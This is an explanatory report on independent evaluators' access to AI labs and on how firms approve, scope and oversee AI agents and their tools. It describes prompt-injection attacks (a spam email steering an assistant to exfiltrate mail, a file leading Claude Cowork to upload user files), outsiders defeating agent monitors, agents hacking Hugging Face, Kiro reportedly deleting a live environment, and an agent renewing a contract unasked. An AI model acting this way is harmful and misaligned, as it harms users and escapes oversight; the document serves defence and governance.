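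| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions | Confidential information and all results on models that OpenAI only uses internally |
| Outside testers under OpenAI's 2025 terms | OpenAI must approve in writing | Confidential information, including the outputs of unreleased models |

The Anthropic rows are based on Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the last row is based on OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under its November announcement, OpenAI can also ask the new assessors to delay publication. It is not allowed to redact a finding from Apollo's reports simply because it is unfavourable.

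Of these evaluators, METR at Anthropic has the most authority. Anthropic has no veto, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Readers who learn of a cut this way can lower their confidence in the conclusion it affects. METR (2025) did this for an earlier Anthropic risk report, comparing the full text with the public version and finding the redactions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report notes.

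Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions, but it has less access to people. It may talk only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the four assessors has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

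OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. That is a fair reply for a pilot. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has also agreed not to withhold data merely because it is unfavourable. But someone who knows of a problem may not be on the approved list, and may not want the company to hear about the conversation. OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during work with outside evaluators. Even if the firings were justified, they will probably make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

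An earlier investigation shows how much a review depends on who selects the evidence. In summer 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, and METR investigated with Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the two groups planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set.

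Outsiders seem to notice things that insiders miss. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which outside researchers tried to defeat the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee found several new vulnerabilities at Anthropic, and another, working with someone from Redwood, found more at OpenAI. This is some evidence that insiders and outsiders make independent errors, but nobody can calculate the correlation between their errors without a count of the vulnerabilities that the companies' engineers found and the outsiders missed.

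The hardest kind of independence to secure here is independence of incentives. OpenAI offers to pay its outside assessors, though never on condition of a particular result, and some decline. According to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research generally asks for a market rate, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. These rules remove the most direct financial pressure, but assessors can still hope for another contract.

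METR relies on donations, and by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Losing a company's goodwill wouldn't threaten its finances, but it still can't evaluate unreleased models without the company's permission. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood stood by their findings and said OpenAI's redactions had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also acknowledged that when they drafted, edited and redacted the report, they were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. This suggests that the need for access can affect a report even when the company doesn't pay the evaluator.

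More access can make an evaluator less independent, because one with a desk and a company laptop has more to lose than one who works from public documents. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. It would protect trade secrets, but it could also leave a small evaluator dependent on a single client. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic requires METR's embedded team not to share its work with METR colleagues who deal with Anthropic on other projects. This limits leaks without restricting where the rest of METR can work.

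Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but concedes the parallel is imperfect. The largest difference is that a regulator assigns the bank's examiners, and the bank can't dismiss them after a harsh report, while Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators and set the terms. The White House accord that AI executives signed in September 2026 calls for independent evaluation but does not specify how it should work. In a signed letter, more than 200 researchers have asked for control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Even if the companies grant all of that, an evaluator who publishes a damaging report will need the company's consent to return.

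## Approving an AI agent for use

Ben's approval of Ana's code covers the version he read, and the system can cancel it if she edits the code afterwards. An agent has no single version, because different people can change different parts of it at different times.

Suppose Ana builds an agent for the accounts department that matches invoices with purchase orders and drafts the payments. When the company approves this agent, it approves six things together:

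- a model version, meaning one particular release of the language model that chooses the agent's actions;
- its instructions, including a limit of $10,000 on any payment it drafts;
- its tools, one for looking up invoices and one for drafting payments;
- its data, meaning the sources it may read, such as purchase orders but not the payroll;
- its identity, the account under which it acts;
- a named owner, in this case Eva, the head of accounts, who answers for what the agent does and can switch it off.

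A change to any of these produces an agent that nobody has approved.

| Part | Example of a change | Why it needs a new approval |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier brings out a newer model | Nobody has tested it with these instructions and tools |
| Instructions | Ana deletes the $10,000 limit | The approver may have relied on the limit |
| Tools | The agent gains a tool that releases payments | It can now pay a supplier alone |
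| Data | The agent starts reading suppliers' emails | Outsiders can now send it false instructions |
| Identity | The agent moves to Ana's own account | It gains every permission she has |
| Owner | Eva leaves the company | Nobody has agreed to answer for its mistakes |

Some changes don't need a full review. New invoices arrive every day, but they don't each need approval because the company has already approved their source. Correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions shouldn't need a full review either, but someone other than Ana should decide which edits are that minor, since deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction.

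An agent can also become more dangerous while all six parts stay the same. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national agencies, describes an imaginary company that checks its purchasing agent's permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over one of the agent's minor tools and can change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alarm. A company should therefore also review an agent after an incident, when other systems begin to depend on it, and on a fixed date.

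Nash and Poland's labelled invoices suggest a way to enforce this. The approval record can list the version of each part, and the system can cancel the approval when any version changes.

### Four roles in one published design

FSI-AgentGov is a set of controls for financial firms that build agents with Microsoft Copilot Studio, a tool for making agents with little programming. It is neither a regulation nor an official Microsoft manual. The GitHub account "judeper" publishes the controls, and the page on separating duties, *Control 2.8*, lists no author or organisation. Firms have to check for themselves whether following the controls meets their legal obligations.

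The page divides the work of building and releasing an agent among four roles. The permissions below come from a more detailed beta version of *Control 2.8*, dated December 2025.

| Role | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (Ana) | Create and edit agents | Review, approve or publish them |
| Reviewer (Ben) | Read every agent and run tests on it | Edit, approve or publish |
| Approver (Carla) | Read agents and settings, and record a decision | Edit or publish |
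| Release manager (Dev) | Import a finished agent into the live system and publish it | Create, edit or approve |

Ana marks her agent as ready for review, and Ben tests it. The workflow then sends the approval request to everyone on the list of approvers except Ana. If nobody else is on the list, the workflow refers the case to the head of AI governance and logs an exception. Firm-wide agents need two approvers. Before Dev publishes the agent, the workflow checks that he isn't its creator or one of its approvers, so a firm-wide agent needs at least five people.

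In Nash and Poland's terms, the roles are static separation because they keep Ana out of the approvers' group. Removing her name from the list for her own agent is dynamic separation, which still works if someone has put her in the wrong group. Dev must also make sure he publishes exactly what Carla approved. If Ana can still edit the agent after Carla's decision, the final version may be one that none of the other four people involved has seen.

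A platform administrator, who configures the system, could undermine these controls by changing who holds which role. The December version therefore gives administrators their powers for at most four hours at a time, after they state a reason and someone senior approves.

The December version includes a script that looks for people who hold conflicting roles. It checks only three of the six possible pairs among the four roles, and none of those three includes reviewers. If Ana were both a developer and a reviewer, she could test her own agent and the script would report no violation.

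The other gap concerns service principals, the accounts that automated programs often use to log in. A service principal belongs to a program and doesn't inherit any user's groups. The February 2026 version of *Control 2.8* warns that role checks based on groups may not apply to these accounts, and tells firms to review the accounts' permissions separately every quarter. An agent that builds other agents could run under one of these accounts and get past a restriction that would stop Ana.

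### Matching the approval to the risk

Requiring five people is excessive for an agent that tidies one employee's notes. *Control 2.8* sets different requirements for three zones. Personal agents need no separation of duties, team agents need an approver other than the creator, and enterprise-wide agents need a different person in each of the four roles.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the Amazon Web Services (AWS) guide to building agents, the Agentic AI Lens, gives the reason for such tiers. Sending every action to a person leads to approvals without real review, while sending none leaves nothing to limit what the agent does on its own. AWS is writing about actions, but the same is true of approving agents. Suppose employees submit 40 agents a month, a careful review takes three hours, and the company's only reviewer has 30 hours a month for reviews.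 Reviewing all 40 leaves 45 minutes for each. If 30 are harmless enough to skip, the reviewer can spend three hours on each of the other ten.

AWS's baseline lets agents read without approval, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter rules for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. A company could place an agent in one of these tiers based on the most serious action it can take, even if that action is rare.

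AWS also lets a reviewer approve a routine operation once and allow later ones that match it, so the reviewer judges those later operations in advance. Approving an agent does this on a larger scale, since Carla decides today about invoices that haven't arrived yet. AWS recommends that such approvals be narrow and revocable, and that the riskier ones be reconfirmed regularly. The same limits therefore suit agents. If Carla approves an agent "to process invoices" and specifies nothing else, she gives up most of her control over it.

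With tiers, some of the risk depends on who assigns them. AWS warns against using a language model that reads the same untrusted material as the request it is classifying, because a hostile document could cause it to mark the request as low-risk. It recommends fixed rules, with a model's classification as an optional addition. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says designers or operators should decide when a person must approve, never the agent. Ana shouldn't assign the tier either, because she could bypass Ben and Carla by calling her agent personal.

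The zones in *Control 2.8* depend largely on who uses the agent, so they can understate the danger of an agent that only Ana uses but that can release payments. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, instead emphasises consequences in a framework it issued to its examiners in November 2026. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) quotes the framework's example of a simple rule-following agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four illustrative tiers, which run from Tier 4, where people control the system and no customer or financial data is exposed, up to Tier 1. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous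 Agents In Banking* (2026) lists seven factors behind the tiers, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and how far the system acts alone.

### Bank models and their validators

Long before they had agents, banks had a version of this separation for statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default. In April 2011 guidance on managing the risk that such models are wrong, the OCC and the Federal Reserve told banks that validators should generally be people who had not developed the model and had no stake in whether it passed.

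Validation had three core elements, according to the consultancy Protiviti (2026): conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and ongoing monitoring. For a credit model, the validator asks whether the method makes sense, compares predicted defaults with actual defaults, and keeps checking the model as conditions change.

The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026, as OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The new guidance also replaces the Federal Reserve's version, known as SR 11-7, and the FDIC's, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). It still covers validation, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It is not binding even for the models it covers, because the OCC will not criticise a bank for failing to comply. The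 three agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents.

The February version of *Control 2.8* cites the 2011 guidance as a reason to separate developers from validators, but the regulators withdrew that guidance two months later. *SR 26-2 / OCC Bulletin 2026-13*, a companion page from the same GitHub account, keeps the 2011 principles as an interim basis for agents. This is sensible for a firm to do, since the people who build an agent want it to pass just as much as the people who build a credit model. But a firm that keeps the principles is applying its own policy, and shouldn't describe them to an auditor as a current regulatory requirement.

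The validator's methods transfer less easily to agents. A credit model gives the same borrower the same score until someone changes the model, so a validator can test it on thousands of past loans. An agent may handle the same invoice differently on two occasions. Testing it on past invoices is also incomplete, because what the agent sees at each step depends on what it did earlier.

### Official guidance on agents

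The OCC's November framework covers agents. Steptoe reports that, under the framework, validating a model once may not be enough when its outputs vary or when updates, new prompts or suppliers' changes alter its behaviour. Changes to an agent's authority or its access to customer information can also alter its risk, even if the model stays the same.

The OCC suggests that, before deploying a system and again after a material change, a bank document what the system is for, who may use it, which data and systems it may reach, and when a person must review its work. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC wants these limits written in terms that someone can test. "Drafts payments of up to $10,000 to suppliers already on file" would meet that standard, but "helps with accounts" would be too vague. The OCC also envisions an inventory that links each use to its owner, provider and permissions.

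The framework is looser on separation of duties. More serious uses "may warrant" more independent validation, but Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the framework assigns no fixed controls to any tier. The paper also reports the OCC's view that reviewers may need the expertise, information, time and authority to refuse, and that a high volume of approvals can make their oversight less effective.

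The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Examiners may still refer to it, so many banks will probably prepare as if it applied. In October, US regulators were already asking banks how they limit, monitor and approve what agents do, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

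The joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK applies beyond banking. The agencies recommend separating duties between agents. For example, one agent might coordinate the work, another read information and a third act on it, with clear boundaries between them. The agencies also want firms to stop agents from changing their own privileges. They do not recommend that different people build, approve and release an agent.

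The agencies recommend that several agents agree on moderate-stakes actions, and that a person also approve high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they all run on the same model, because even different models often make the same mistakes. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would rule out Ana's payment agent however many people approved it, and it is hard to reconcile with their advice on high-stakes actions.

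NIST's version of its security controls for agents may take some time. In January, NIST (2026) scheduled it as the last of five reports and planned to publish drafts of the first two by June. By late October, the project's page listed neither draft.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose Ana's agent uses a model that runs on the supplier's computers, and the supplier replaces the model with a new version under the same name. The company hasn't changed the agent's instructions or permissions, and the record still shows Carla's approval, but she approved the agent with the old version of the model.

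Cancelling approvals automatically doesn't help if the company's software can't detect the change. The best protection is to choose a supplier that offers fixed versions of its model, so that the company decides when to switch and can test the new model first. However, the company may miss improvements while it stays on a fixed version, and the supplier will eventually retire that version.

If no fixed version is available, the contract can require the vendor to notify the bank of model changes. The OCC's framework encourages banks to consider this, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. Such a clause may not be enough, though. Greenberg Traurig points out that many vendors build their products on another company's model, and the bank has no contract with that company. The vendor might learn of a change no sooner than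 the bank does.

The company can also run the same test invoices through the agent every morning and suspend it if the results get worse. With 200 invoices, it would have a 98% chance of seeing a fault that affects one invoice in 50, but only about a 10% chance if the fault affects one in 2,000. These tests can reveal that a model has changed, but an agent can still pass them after a change.

For an agent that summarises public documents, Carla could reasonably approve whatever version the supplier currently offers. She would then be trusting the supplier's own testing, and the approval record should include this. For the payment agent, she should approve one version and require that, if the company learns of a change, the agent stops drafting payments until Ben has tested the new version.

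### When an employee shares an unregistered agent

Ben builds an agent that answers questions about supplier contracts. He uses it alone for a month, which a firm following *Control 2.8* would allow without a second person's approval. Then he shares it with forty colleagues without telling anyone who approves agents.

The model, instructions, tools, data, identity and owner are unchanged, but the agent reads contracts with Ben's permissions, so a colleague who isn't allowed to open a contract can now ask the agent what is in it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre calls this pattern a confused deputy, in which someone with few privileges uses a more privileged agent to do what they couldn't do directly. Besides those six parts, an approval therefore needs to state the permitted use, including who may use the agent. Mayer Brown reports that the OCC similarly suggests a system approved for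 internal research may need another review before customers use it. The OCC also suggests that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable, so Ben couldn't justify sharing the agent by showing that all its answers were correct.

To find such agents, the security agencies recommend keeping a register, refusing access to any agent that isn't on it, and regularly comparing it with the agents that are running. This works for agents with their own accounts, but Ben's agent uses his account, so the contract system admits it as Ben, who is an authorized user.

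The agent is easier to catch when Ben tries to share it. A company can withhold permission to publish agents, and *Control 2.8* lists a companion tool that enforces limits on sharing and routes exceptions to an approver. Neither measure would stop Ben from writing an agent outside Copilot Studio and emailing the program to his colleagues.

Once the company finds the agent, it should suspend the sharing and review the agent as a new one, since there is no earlier approval to update. Punishing Ben might discourage others from registering their agents, but the speed of approval probably matters more. Like Nash and Poland's password borrowers, employees who expect to wait six weeks for approval will share agents without it. For a team agent like Ben's, *Control 2.8* calls only for approval by someone other than the creator, which a company could manage within a day or two.

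## Granting tools and permissions to an agent

Carla approved Ana's payment agent with two tools, one for looking up invoices and one for drafting payments. A few months later, an accounting software firm brings out an MCP server with four tools, which look up invoices, draft payments, create suppliers and release payments. Its lookup tool is much faster than the company's own, so Ana asks whether her agent can use the new server. The company then has four decisions to make.

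| Decision | Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the server | May any of the company's agents connect to it? | Yes, to the current version |
| Grant a tool | Which of its tools may Ana's agent use? | Look up invoices and draft payments |
| Set scope and duration | On what, up to what limit, and until when? | Existing suppliers, up to $10,000, until the end of March |
| Approve a call | May this one action go ahead? | Yes, draft this $7,000 payment |

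Admitting the server leaves open which agents may use which of its tools. The security team may have checked that the firm is reputable and the connection secure, but not whether an agent that drafts payments should also release them. If every approved agent may use every tool on an admitted server, admitting this one to give Ana faster lookups also lets her agent release payments.

Some software merges the first two decisions by default. In Amazon's cloud, agents can reach their tools through a shared gateway. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* warns that when an administrator adds a server to the gateway, any agent that can reach the gateway can immediately use the server's tools. To prevent this, the company has to add separate rules that refuse every call they don't expressly allow.

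A call can be within a tool's spending limit and still be unacceptable. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it to keep processing invoices. The vendor and amount may be within the agent's limits, but the renewal commits the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. The company could restrict the agent's permission to invoices for goods already received, or require a person to approve any new commitment.

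The Model Context Protocol has no built-in step that checks whether this agent may use this tool, with these details, at this time, as Microsoft pointed out in April 2026. Written instructions are a poor substitute for that check. When Microsoft relied on them alone in an internal test with 45 hostile prompts, about 27% of the attacks succeeded. The test was small, and Microsoft was promoting its own open-source toolkit for checking calls, but even a far lower rate would be too high for a tool that releases payments.

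### Admitting an MCP server

Microsoft's *Define MCP Server and Tool Approval Policy* describes three ways MCP servers reach a company that uses the Agent 365 platform. Microsoft adds servers to its catalogue, other software firms publish theirs, and the company's developers build some. None of these routes requires a security review by default.

Microsoft recommends a different level of scrutiny for each type of server. It has already tested the catalogue servers for accuracy, speed and reliability, but these tests can't show whether a company's accounts agents should have access to them. The company should also assess the vendor if the server comes from another firm, and review the code and design if the server was built in-house.

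The reviewers can be the security team, the engineers who run the platform, or a joint board. Microsoft doesn't specify who should make the request, but the agent's owner is a sensible choice. Eva knows which task the agent can't do well without the new tool, and she will answer for what it does. If Ana had written the server, she would be its maker and shouldn't review it.

Putting Microsoft's and AWS's advice together, the company could handle the accounting firm's server like this:

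1. Eva requests the lookup tool for the payment agent and explains what the agent will do with it.
2. The reviewers establish which data the server can read, what it can change, and whether it sends anything to other systems.
3. They check how the server verifies who is calling and whether it keeps a usable log.
4. They assess the vendor. If the server runs on the vendor's computers, they also examine how the vendor handles data, and restrict the server's network connections.
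5. They enter the approved version, its permissions, the sensitivity of its data, the review date and an expiry date in a register.
6. An administrator grants the lookup tool to the payment agent alone.

The register has to control what agents can call. AWS lists a register that is only a document as a common mistake, because agents can still use tools that aren't in it. For coding software, AWS describes a list of approved servers that each program downloads when it starts and then typically every 24 hours. The program blocks any server that isn't on the list and shuts down any that the company has removed from it. A server newly found to be malicious could keep running for most of a day, so the company also needs a faster way to shut it down.

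The company should review a server again when its version changes or its approval expires. AWS recommends locking servers to the approved version, so that agents don't pick up a new one before anyone has reviewed it. It also recommends removing expired tools automatically. This is safer than leaving old approvals in place, but the reviews take time. A company with 60 servers and six-month approvals has ten repeat reviews a month, on top of any new requests. If the reviewers fall behind, tools that people depend on will stop working, and managers will want to extend the expiry dates without a review. Longer approvals for servers that only read harmless data would make that less likely.

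### Forbidden combinations

Two tools that are each safe for an agent to hold can be dangerous together. For example, paying a new supplier involves creating the supplier's record, entering an invoice and releasing the payment. The table shows what a dishonest or mistaken agent could do with more than one of the tools for these steps.

| Tools the agent holds | What it can do | What another party must still do |
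|---|---|---|
| Create supplier, enter invoice | Prepare a payment to a supplier that doesn't exist | Release the payment |
| Create supplier, release payment | Invent a supplier and release any payment to it | Enter an invoice |
| Enter invoice, release payment | Pay an existing supplier for goods that never arrived | Nothing |
| All three | Pay a supplier that doesn't exist | Nothing |

The safest arrangement is to give the tools for creating suppliers, entering invoices and releasing payments to three different agents. A company with only two agents could let one of them create suppliers and enter invoices, provided that whoever releases the payment confirms that the supplier exists. It should never let one agent both enter invoices and release payments, because that agent could pay a false invoice without anyone else's involvement. Splitting the tools among three agents does little to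 prevent theft if one employee instructs all three.

Whoever grants a tool therefore needs to see which tools the agent already has. Carla may reasonably give an agent the invoice tool in January and Ben the release tool in June, without either noticing the combination. Removing the first tool before granting the second isn't enough, because the agent could still release a payment for an invoice it entered earlier. Nash and Poland's labels would reveal this conflict because they record who has performed each step on an invoice.

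Checks on single calls can miss harmful combinations, since each call is allowed on its own. Microsoft says its toolkit doesn't yet detect harmful sequences of permitted calls. OpenAI advises companies to test tools both individually and in combination. Its examples of combinations include an agent that can read sensitive data and send messages outside the company, and one that can run commands on a computer with unrestricted network access.

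Listing every pair of tools that an agent shouldn't have together soon becomes impractical. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three tools to 780 with 40, and some risks arise only when an agent has three particular tools at once. It is easier to group tools by the kind of power they give an agent and forbid certain combinations of groups.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, takes this approach to prompt injection. In such an attack, someone plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Meta considers three properties:

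- the agent can process untrustworthy input, such as emails from strangers;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these within a session, which is one stretch of work that starts with no earlier material in the model's context. If an agent needs all three, a person has to approve its actions, or the company has to validate them in some other reliable way.

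In Meta's main example, a spam message contains instructions for an email assistant to collect private emails and send them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so the developer can prevent it by removing any one. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, or work in a test environment with no private data. Or it could keep full access but need the user's approval before writing to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient.

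Which restrictions an agent needs depends on what it is for. Meta describes a coding agent that has to change a company's internal systems quickly, without a person approving each step. Because the agent needs access to those systems and the power to change them, its developers filter what it reads by author. A travel assistant has to search the web and also knows its user's private details, so it asks for confirmation before it books or pays for anything.

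Ana's payment agent has all three properties. It reads invoices that outsiders wrote, it can see the company's purchase orders, and it drafts payments. If Ben checks each payment before releasing it, the company has the supervision that Meta asks for. If the agent could also email suppliers, Ben's check on payments wouldn't stop it from sending them the purchase orders.

A company needs both Meta's Rule of Two and the payment table because they guard against different dangers. Under Meta's rule, an agent that works only from trusted internal records could both enter invoices and release payments, so it could pay for goods that never arrived. The rule would require supervision for an agent that reads suppliers' emails, searches contracts and sends replies, even though that agent has no payment tool.

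Reviewers can also easily misjudge whether an agent has the first property. They may have approved a server that reads files from GitHub, but the files can come from anyone. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* notes that auditing any connector doesn't audit the data that comes through it.

Starting a new session doesn't always remove planted instructions either. Anthropic reports that agents carry a growing share of their context from one session to the next, in memory files for example, and planted instructions can persist there. The same problem arises when one agent reads the web and passes a summary to another that can reach private data and send messages. Neither agent may appear to have all three properties, but the summary may still contain the attacker's instructions, so the second agent's developers should treat it as untrusted input.

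Meta acknowledges that its rule has limits, since users may approve actions without reading them and the rule isn't meant to protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive permissions. Agent mistakes and excessive permissions were the issues in a dispute about an outage at Amazon, which nobody has attributed to an attack.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported on it the following February, and Amazon published a rebuttal. Both agree that an engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, but they disagree about what caused the outage.

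Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had allowed Kiro to make changes and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. The interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions, and the engineers hadn't needed a second person's approval, which would normally be required. Amazon employees also described an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. A senior employee called the two outages small but entirely foreseeable.

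Amazon blamed user error, saying that someone had misconfigured a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual change. The interruption was brief, affected one service in one of 39 regions, and led to no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false, and later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in the company.

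TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If it did, the two explanations are compatible, because the role would have given the engineer too many permissions and Kiro would have used them in a way the engineer might not have. Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake by hand. But the choice of tool still matters, since an engineer who had to type the command to delete a live system might have stopped to think.

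Of the four decisions, the scope of the grant most clearly failed. A narrower role could have prevented the deletion whether the engineer or Kiro attempted it, and even if nobody reviewed the command. A second approver might also have prevented it, but only if they saw the command and recognised what it would do.

After the outage, AWS introduced mandatory peer review for production access, meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack notes that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague approves the engineer's access only at the start of a session, they may never see what the agent does later. Having the colleague approve each change would give them a chance to stop a deletion, but it would take more of their time.

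The work of approving an agent's actions may be manageable if people review only those that change something. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that the Kiro team uses to investigate alarms on its own live systems. Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and the team can put controls on the rest. An investigation with 1,000 calls would therefore have 31 that might need approval. Some reads need limits too, because, as OpenAI warns, the disclosure of sensitive data cannot always be undone. Somarouthu's description of reads as safe and reversible is true only of their effect on the system.

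### The dispute over Amazon's retail outages

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices, and more than 22,000 users reported problems. The Financial Times reported that Dave Treadwell, who runs the technology behind the shops, planned new limits on how engineers use AI. According to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026), the reported limits included requiring senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

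Amazon denied introducing such a requirement. In its published reply, it said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a user error affect more than it should have.

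An internal briefing document complicates this account. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's report that the document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting. The report doesn't establish whether the deletion was an attempt to hide an embarrassing cause or a correction of an early draft.

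Amazon does appear to have tightened approvals in general. NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day programme covering about 335 of the most important retail systems. Engineers had to get two people to review any change to these systems and had to record the change in an approval tool. Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports this programme alongside Amazon's denial. The programme and the denial are consistent if the rule applied to every change on those systems, because engineers who used AI would then have faced the same new requirement as everyone else.

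Requiring review for changes to particular systems has an advantage over requiring it for changes that involved AI, because a company always knows which system a change affects. According to Amazon, the engineer who followed the bad advice didn't deploy any AI-written code, so a rule about AI-written code would not have covered the change. A rule about AI-assisted changes might have covered it, but only if the engineer had declared the use of AI.

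A senior reviewer might have known that the wiki was out of date, but a reviewer who relied on the same wiki would probably have approved the change, as Citibank's reviewers approved the Revlon payment.

The outage on 5 March exposed a different weakness. According to the internal documents that NDTV cites, it led to 6.3 million lost orders and followed a change that someone had deployed without using the formal documentation and approval process. The deployment system has to block any change that lacks the required approvals, because a second reviewer wouldn't have stopped a change that skipped review.

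It is hard to estimate from either episode how many failures a second approval prevents. Amazon has not published outage counts with and without peer review, and it introduced peer review alongside other safeguards after the Kiro outage, so a fall in outages would be hard to attribute to any one of them. The peer review requirement does suggest that Amazon thought unreviewed access was too risky, whether or not AI was to blame.

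### When a grant outlives its basis

A grant can be correct when the company makes it and become dangerous later, even if nobody changes the company's record of it. The accounting firm's lookup tool might only read invoices when the reviewers test it. If the firm later lets the tool correct invoices too, Ana's agent can alter invoices that Carla approved it only to read.

The risk depends partly on where the tool runs. As Anthropic explains, a company can inspect a locally installed tool and pin its version. A tool on someone else's computers, like a supplier-hosted model, can change at any time after approval, whatever version the register lists.

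OpenAI recommends blocking new actions until the tool's owner has reviewed them. A company's gateway could do this by comparing the server's current list of tools with the approved one and refusing any tool that is new or has a different description. This catches changes that the vendor declares, but not a tool that keeps its name and description and starts copying each invoice to another company. To guard against that, the company can run the server on its own computers, if the vendor allows it, or limit the data the server can access.

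Expiry dates limit how long an undetected change can last. If the company reviews a remote tool every 90 days and the tool changes on a random day, the change goes unreviewed for 45 days on average, assuming the reviewer notices it at the next review. For a task that takes an afternoon, the company could end the grant when the task is finished. The agent would then have to request the tool again for the next task, and the company could check whether the agent still needs it.

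Granting network access raises a related problem. Companies often limit an agent to an allowlist of internet addresses. Each entry permits everything the agent can do at that address, though an administrator may think of it only as a place the agent may contact. If Ana's agent may contact the bank's system to check balances, and the bank accepts payment instructions at the same address, the allowlist permits both. The company then depends on the agent's credentials, or on the bank, to allow balance checks but block payments.

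Anthropic has concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of every function available at that address. It learned this from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. The agent has to contact Anthropic's own servers, so their address was on its allowlist. Outsiders showed that a malicious file could lead the agent to upload a user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter worked as designed, because the files were going to an approved address. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the credential it issued for that session, which blocks uploads to other people's accounts.

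An administrator who adds an address to an agent's allowlist should ask what the agent could send there and to whose account. Many popular services let anyone open an account and receive files, so a well-known name is little reassurance.

Withdrawing a grant can also take more than one step. OpenAI warns that other services may hold valid credentials after an agent is stopped, and that cancelling the agent's credentials doesn't stop work already under way. If Eva switches off the payment agent, someone still has to cancel any access it has passed on and check for payments in progress.

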